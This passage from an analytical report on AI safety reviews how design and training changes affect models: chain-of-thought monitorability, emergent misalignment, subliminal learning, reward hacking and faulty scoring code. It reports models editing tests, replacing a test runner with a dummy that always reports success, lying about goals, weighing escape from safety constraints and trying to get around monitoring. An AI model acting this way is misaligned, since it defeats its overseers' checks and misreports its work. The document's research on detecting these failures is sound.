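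Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm over architecture. In a statement that Raschka quotes, he wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability.

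His figure rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that reasons for thousands of steps in hidden states, because such a model would be far more than twice as deep as GPT-4. But the figure is compatible with a significant increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. In their view, even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth. They conclude only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the decline.

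Raschka thinks Astra is probably looped but doubts looping made its reasoning harder to monitor. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and need less backtracking. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and he doubts anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, though not consistently fewer overall.

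This is a good reason not to attribute every short chain of thought to looping. Looping could still contribute, because extra computation within each pass could be part of what makes the model more capable. Whatever the cause, shorter reasoning leaves a monitor with less to read, and Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

Outsiders cannot determine whether looping is the main reason Astra is hard to monitor. OpenAI could get much closer to an answer by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they are looped, and measuring how much each can do without writing out its reasoning. If looping is mainly responsible, developers can stop using it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that OpenAI's explanation, rising capability, would be extremely bad news, since any better model would then be harder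 to monitor. The commentary also mentions that recent training text may contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, a possible cause that OpenAI did not consider.

### What else makes reasoning harder to monitor

Two months later, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), on which Pachocki was an adviser. It covers pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote. Its two indirect measures are how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in its chain of thought, which the paper calls *controllability*.

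| Change | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Better text prediction after pretraining | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes in architecture | Improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control what it writes may never use that ability to mislead anyone. Still, the combined results led the company to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This matters because the company calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

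The findings support Pachocki's claim in the Astra dispute that monitorability can decline without a new architecture, and also his critics' claim that architecture can contribute. These general findings do not show how much architecture contributed in Astra's case.

Models' ability to control their chains of thought may also be changing quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little of this control and that further training after pretraining tended to reduce it. By November, the company reported that reinforcement learning could increase it. A company that had approved a training recipe based on the March result would have needed to check again within the year.

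Other organisations also see a decline in monitorability. AISI tests leading models before their release, and its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's reasoning remains legible and informative. A decline at three companies suggests that the cause is not specific to Astra, but architecture cannot be ruled out because all three keep their designs secret.

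A rule against every design that improves unwritten reasoning would ban almost everything that makes a language model better, because this ability is linked to text prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are reliably more capable without a chain of thought. SwiGLU lowers perplexity, so if the pattern holds here, it also made models slightly better at unwritten reasoning, even though it left their depth unchanged.

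A workable rule would be to check whether a design increases a model's unwritten reasoning by more than engineers would expect from its improvement in prediction. Suppose ordinary models at a certain perplexity can silently complete tasks that take a person ten minutes, while a looped model at the same perplexity can complete twenty-minute tasks. The extra ten minutes would be a reason to treat looping as a risk in its own right. The post argues that looping can add to the effect of lower perplexity. It also calls on all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models, as OpenAI has done. Without such figures, outsiders have no baseline for judging a new design.

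Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that a design change removes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own answer. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. The reward does not involve a monitor, which avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. Even so, Sheffield and colleagues urge caution about any training on the chain of thought. Nobody has shown that the method would restore monitorability lost through greater depth in a frontier model, so it does not yet justify accepting a harmful design in the expectation of repairing it later.

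### What a company could require before training

An engineer can calculate depth from an exact description of the design and a decision about which points people can read, without knowing why the design lowers the loss. A legibility requirement for this side effect could therefore be much easier to meet than a requirement to explain why the design works.

The calculation is also fast enough to use during an automated search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator reads a network's code and returns an upper limit on its depth in a few seconds, before the network is trained. Its limits for Gemma 3 were 27% to 29% higher than careful calculations by hand, which can take several hours. A company could tell its agents to discard or set aside any design above a certain depth. Without such a rule, a search that rewards only low loss for a given amount of computing power would tend to favour looping,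 for the same reason that human engineers do. A person should decide which points count as readable, because an agent that decided this could improve a design's rating without changing the design.

In the two best-documented cases, depth did not predict monitorability. DiffusionGemma had a very high possible depth but was about as monitorable as an ordinary model, while Astra became much less monitorable even though its depth was at most twice GPT-4's. Depth can give early warning of one kind of risk, but low depth is not enough to approve a model. A company would also have to measure monitorability after training, and again after any reinforcement learning that might change how the model writes.

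Where to set the limit is a matter of judgement. Astra would have passed a limit of twice GPT-4's depth, but might not have passed a rule that required an explanation for any doubling since the company's previous model. The stricter rule seems better, because several doublings could each look modest but add up to a large change. Instead of banning a design that exceeds the limit, the company could require the team to compare models with and without the change, or to show, as Engels and colleagues did, that people can read what passes between steps.

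Outsiders would need some information to check any of this, and companies do not want to publish their architectures. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company report the depth of a secret design as a multiple of the depth of a public one, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's statement about Astra came close to this, but it compared Astra with GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has never published either. Outsiders would have learned more from a comparison with Gemma 3, which would still have revealed little about how Astra works.

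Davies and Bearman propose a wider set of disclosures. Companies would give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They would also report how easily people can read the reasoning, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all of this, but the list is practical because each item has been reported by at least one company.

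Publishing the figures may not change what companies do. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, faced heavy criticism, and released the model anyway. A company that wants a depth limit or a monitorability score to influence its decisions should set the threshold before training begins, when the design is still easy to give up.

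## Rewards, training data and the parts that tests can settle

A model's behaviour depends heavily on its training recipe, so two models with the same architecture can behave very differently. Several recipe changes that looked narrow or harmless have altered models in ways nobody expected.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (briefly trained it further) on 6,000 programming tasks with sample answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some answers offered violent advice or suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named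 the effect *emergent misalignment*.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that training on insecure code did not produce the effect when the examples presented the code as educational. An engineer who inspected only the programs could have missed this difference in presentation.

Standard tests can miss the problem too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. But when instructed to format its answers as Python code, a version trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The educational examples had a similar hidden effect on GPT-4.1. Developers rarely train on purely bad data, so they are probably more likely to encounter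 this hidden form of the problem than the original one.

The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, using questions from outside the subject of the training. For each kind they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

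where *r* is the share of answers that show the misbehaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the model has become worse by half of the amount possible. The average for a model ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The low score may say little about Qwen's character, since the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

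Insecure code had a much weaker effect on these models than on GPT-4o. On the eight questions that most studies use, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale above. A company that asked only the usual questions would have missed the change. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

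Researchers still disagree about the cause. A popular explanation is that the training strengthens an "evil persona" that the model had already learned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model misbehaved more on the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the effect by about half even though the content stayed the same.

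Earlier studies suggested that a little good data could quickly realign a misaligned model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw the same effect at first, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. Most of the rapid realignment disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up another's preference from training data that contains no mention of it. They called this *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. After removing any answer that contained anything else, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. They saw this effect when the teacher and student shared a base model,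 but not when their base models differed.

This matters for AI-found designs because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and an agent could easily propose a new way of producing or selecting such text. Reviewers would need to do more than read the text before approving the change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect with computer code, even after a program had removed the target word and another model had checked for subtler references. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest checking how training on the data would change the student's parameters. In their experiments, this change was related to the trait they had given the teacher.

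The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it in open models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how complicated it can be. In one experiment, the original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when they removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training, with the rank 32 figure falling from 50% to 13%.

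These results make it unlikely that every model-written data set passes on hidden traits. They do not rule out the danger for commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues reliably saw the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. An engineer approving a data set would need to know the fine-tuning method as well as the data.

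### Learning to cheat for a reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its reward in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model that should repair a program might instead edit the test that checks it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else such a model learns. The researchers gave a model information about possible cheats, then trained it on programming tasks used in the company's real training, where those cheats worked.

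The model learned to cheat. It also tried to undermine research meant to prevent cheating and lied about its goals, according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*. In one test, hackers offered to free it if it built them a back door. It refused, but in its reasoning it weighed the chance of escaping its safety constraints against the risk of being caught. A test that recorded only the refusal would have counted this as good behaviour.

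Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes work at AISI with open models. The researchers reliably produced cheating, but misalignment varied by model and test. One of their worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. In two of the four models, training on documents about cheating raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began.

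In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out such documents and let two models discover the cheats themselves. Both came to cheat often, yet they scored about zero on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one failure that was present before training. The models could still become misaligned, and both did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them as Betley's team had. The results may differ because the documents taught earlier models to see cheating as part of a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov also could not rule out that the new training was too weak.

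*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a much larger test that Anthropic has since run. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to get answers and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. In tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaving would not raise the score, the trained model appeared aligned. Together, the studies give strong evidence that bad rewards teach cheating and weaker evidence about how far the damage spreads. They also show that a company should test models both when they can see a score to gain and when they can't.

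Character training did not prevent the problem in a smaller model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against gaming tests, and then rewarded it for breaking them. It still learned to cheat on programming tasks. In a separate experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. By the end, 92% of the character-trained model's harmful answers came after reasoning that its rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. A developer therefore cannot assume that earlier safety training will make up for a badly chosen reward.

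### Checking that a faster program gives the same answer

A new *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, is a different kind of change because its correct output is already known. If an agent finds a faster way to multiply two matrices, engineers can give the old and new kernels the same inputs and compare the outputs, without knowing how the agent found the improvement.

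They should not expect every digit to match. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 2,048 unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Engineers usually accept a new output *y′* in place of the old output *y* if

$$|y' - y| \le a + b\,|y|$$

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *b* a relative one. With *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.01, an output of 2 may differ by up to 0.021. A third calculation at higher precision can show whether the new kernel is less accurate than the old one or merely rounds differently.

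Such a test can still miss problems in two ways. Small errors can add up over many layers, so engineers should also compare the predictions of the whole model. And a faulty kernel may work on every input they try. Suppose it processes text in blocks of 128 tokens and mishandles an incomplete last block. A million random tests with texts of 1,024 tokens would all pass, because 1,024 is a multiple of 128. An engineer who had read the code would know to try texts of 127 and 129 tokens. A description of what a kernel does is therefore useful even when nobody needs an explanation of why it helps.

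### Optimizers, schedules and normalization

Developers usually choose an optimizer, like a kernel, to make training faster. But two optimizers can produce different networks with equally good training scores, so comparing outputs number by number would not settle whether one can safely replace the other. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on speed and too little on what each optimizer leads a network to learn. In one of the paper's small examples, networks learned pairs of handwritten digits in turn. Those trained with Adam, the long-standing default, forgot the earlier digits much more sharply than those trained with another optimizer, Shampoo.

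Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, shows how a change made for speed can have this kind of effect. At each step, an optimizer has a matrix *G* of proposed adjustments. Mathematicians can split it into separate directions, *U* and *V*, and the strength of each direction, *S*. Muon keeps the directions and makes all their strengths equal:

$$G = U S V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad U V^{\top}$$

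Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed the consequences in a simple network. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, taking time proportional to 1/*s* for a pattern of strength *s*. A simplified version of Muon works on all patterns at once and takes time proportional to √*s*. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn the stronger one.

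Dragutinović and colleagues then trained image networks on handwritten digits, adding to each picture a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When they later made the two clues disagree, the network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied mainly on the pixel. Neither optimizer was always better, since Muon learned more about the digits when the pixel was bright enough.

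In another task, a network had to connect seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. Gradient descent found the common rule and handled the other 35. Simplified Muon failed on those 35 despite a perfect training score, so the training score could not reveal the difference.

The networks in these studies were tiny, and none of the experiments measured honesty or obedience in a large language model. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reaches a more favourable view of Muon, though it compares Muon with a different optimizer. It seems well established that optimizers can affect what a network learns, but whether they affect a chatbot's character is mostly a guess.

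Training a model for longer could change its character even after its score on the task has stopped improving. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code mastered that task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early often avoided the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether the highest learning rate and the final reduction in that rate affect how much a small model forgets in later training. That could matter for safety if the model forgot how to refuse dangerous requests.

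The main question about a normalization method is which numbers it combines. A method that handles each token separately cannot leak information between examples the way batch normalization did, and an engineer can tell which kind a method is by reading its formula.

### When the scoring code is wrong

An error in the code that scores, filters or monitors models is especially dangerous because it can make every other component look safe. Suppose that a judge program recognises a share *d* of misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share *e* of good ones. If the true rate of misalignment is *r*, the measured rate will be

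$$m = d\,r + e\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a new training recipe doubles the true rate from 1% to 2% but also makes the model write fewer confused answers, which the judge had been mistaking for misaligned ones. If *d* is 80% and *e* falls from 3% to 1%, the measured rate drops from 3.8% to 2.6%, and the company would conclude that the recipe had made its model safer.

Before repeating Anthropic's study, Golechha and colleagues had to correct graders that marked gibberish and academic discussion as misaligned. Li and colleagues compared their AI judge's scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That may be enough to find a broad trend, but it is weak support for an exact failure rate.

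Models can also tamper with the scoring itself. Yudelson and Ivanov built one environment with many different tests, hoping that no single cheat would work on all of them. GPT-OSS 120b replaced the program that ran the tests' commands with a dummy that always reported success.

Besides keeping scoring code out of agents' reach, a company should avoid changing a model and its scoring code at the same time. If it has to replace a judge, it can run the old and new judges on the same saved answers, including some that people have already marked, and look at every kind of case where the two judges disagree.

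### Sorting the components

The table below applies the graded view to the main parts of a model and its training. The last column rates the evidence for each row's safety effect.

| Component | How a change could affect safety | Can developers measure it before use? | Explanation needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Wrong results on unusual inputs | Yes, by comparing outputs | Description | Strong, because the right answer is known |
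| Activation function | More capable unwritten reasoning | Mostly, in smaller models | Description | Weak, since few people have looked |
| Normalization | Leaks between examples, unstable training | Mostly, if they repeat the check for new tasks | Description, and side effects if it combines examples | Strong for leaks in image and speech networks |
| Optimizer and schedule | Different patterns learned, safety training forgotten | Partly | Description, and side effects if used in safety training | Good for small networks, thin for chatbots |
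| Architecture | More reasoning that people cannot read | Partly, by calculating depth | Side effects | Moderate |
| Training data and filters | New traits, sometimes only in certain contexts | Partly, as standard questions can miss them | Side effects | Strong that it happens, weak on why |
| Reward | Cheating, sometimes wider misbehaviour | Partly, if tests include a score to gain | Side effects | Strong for cheating, mixed for the rest |
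| Scoring and monitoring code | False evidence about everything else | Yes, for errors that known cases can expose | Description and side effects | Strong |

Where the table requires a check for side effects, the team must also be able to describe the change. No row requires the team to explain why the change helps. For example, researchers could test what else a model learned from insecure code without knowing why the code was easy to learn.

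### Four invented changes

Imagine that agents at an AI company propose four changes in the same week.

The first is a kernel that makes attention 20% faster. Its outputs stay within tolerance on random inputs and on awkward sequence lengths that an engineer chose after reading the code. The whole model makes nearly the same predictions as before. The company can adopt the kernel without asking the agent to explain why it works.

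The second is an activation function that adds a small sine wave to Swish: *z* · σ(1.4*z*) + 0.02 sin(3*z*). It lowers the loss slightly at three model sizes. The function acts on each number separately, so it cannot pass information between examples, and it adds only a few steps to each layer's opaque serial depth. If the model's ability to reason without writing out its steps improves no more than expected from the lower loss, the company can use the function without knowing why the sine wave helps.

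The third is a data filter. A language model rates each document, and training uses only the top 40%. This improves mathematics scores. The company should find out what the filter removes, because it may be discarding conversations in which an assistant admits uncertainty or refuses a request. Engineers could train one small model on the filtered documents and another on a random 40%, then compare several kinds of misbehaviour, using some questions that resemble the documents the filter favours. If the rating model has the same base model as the one being trained, they should also consider subliminal learning. The experiments described above used text that the teacher had written, so they do not directly show that a model could pass on a trait by selecting documents other people wrote.

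The fourth adds a term to the reward for programming tasks. The model already gets 1 point if the final tests pass, and will now get up to 0.2 more for running commands that succeed:

$$R = \text{pass} + 0.2 \times \frac{\text{successful commands}}{\text{all commands}}$$

The agent reports that this teaches the model to work more carefully. But a model that runs ten commands, three of which reveal mistakes in its own work, gets a bonus of only 0.14. One that avoids checking its work can get the full 0.2, and so can one that replaces the test program with a dummy. The company should reject this version even if it raises the average score. Working out what the bonus rewards takes a few minutes, while retraining a model that had learned to hide its mistakes would take much longer.

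### Whether surprises defeat the sorting

The sorting is open to the same objection as Boeing's grading of MCAS, because a serious side effect may be one that nobody expected. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. A table written in 2024 might have put a small set of programming examples in a low category, and today's table could contain a similar mistake. The most doubtful rating is the low one for activation functions, since it rests partly on how rarely anyone has looked for their side effects.

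But researchers can learn from a surprise. After Betley's discovery, other teams worked out which questions were most likely to expose the problem, and Li and colleagues could estimate this before training. Their measure helps engineers decide where to look for misalignment, but it does not show whether a new data set will cause it.

A company could test the sorting by grading its next few hundred AI-found changes before seeing any safety results. It would then run the same wide set of tests on all of them, and people who did not know the grades would judge which side effects were serious. The sorting would have failed if low-grade changes caused serious side effects about as often as high-grade ones. With 100 changes in each of two groups, a difference between rates of 2% and 15% would usually be clear.

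Until somebody runs such a trial, a company should run the full set of tests on a random share of its low-grade changes. A single serious side effect would be a reason to raise the grade of that whole kind of component and recheck the changes already in use.
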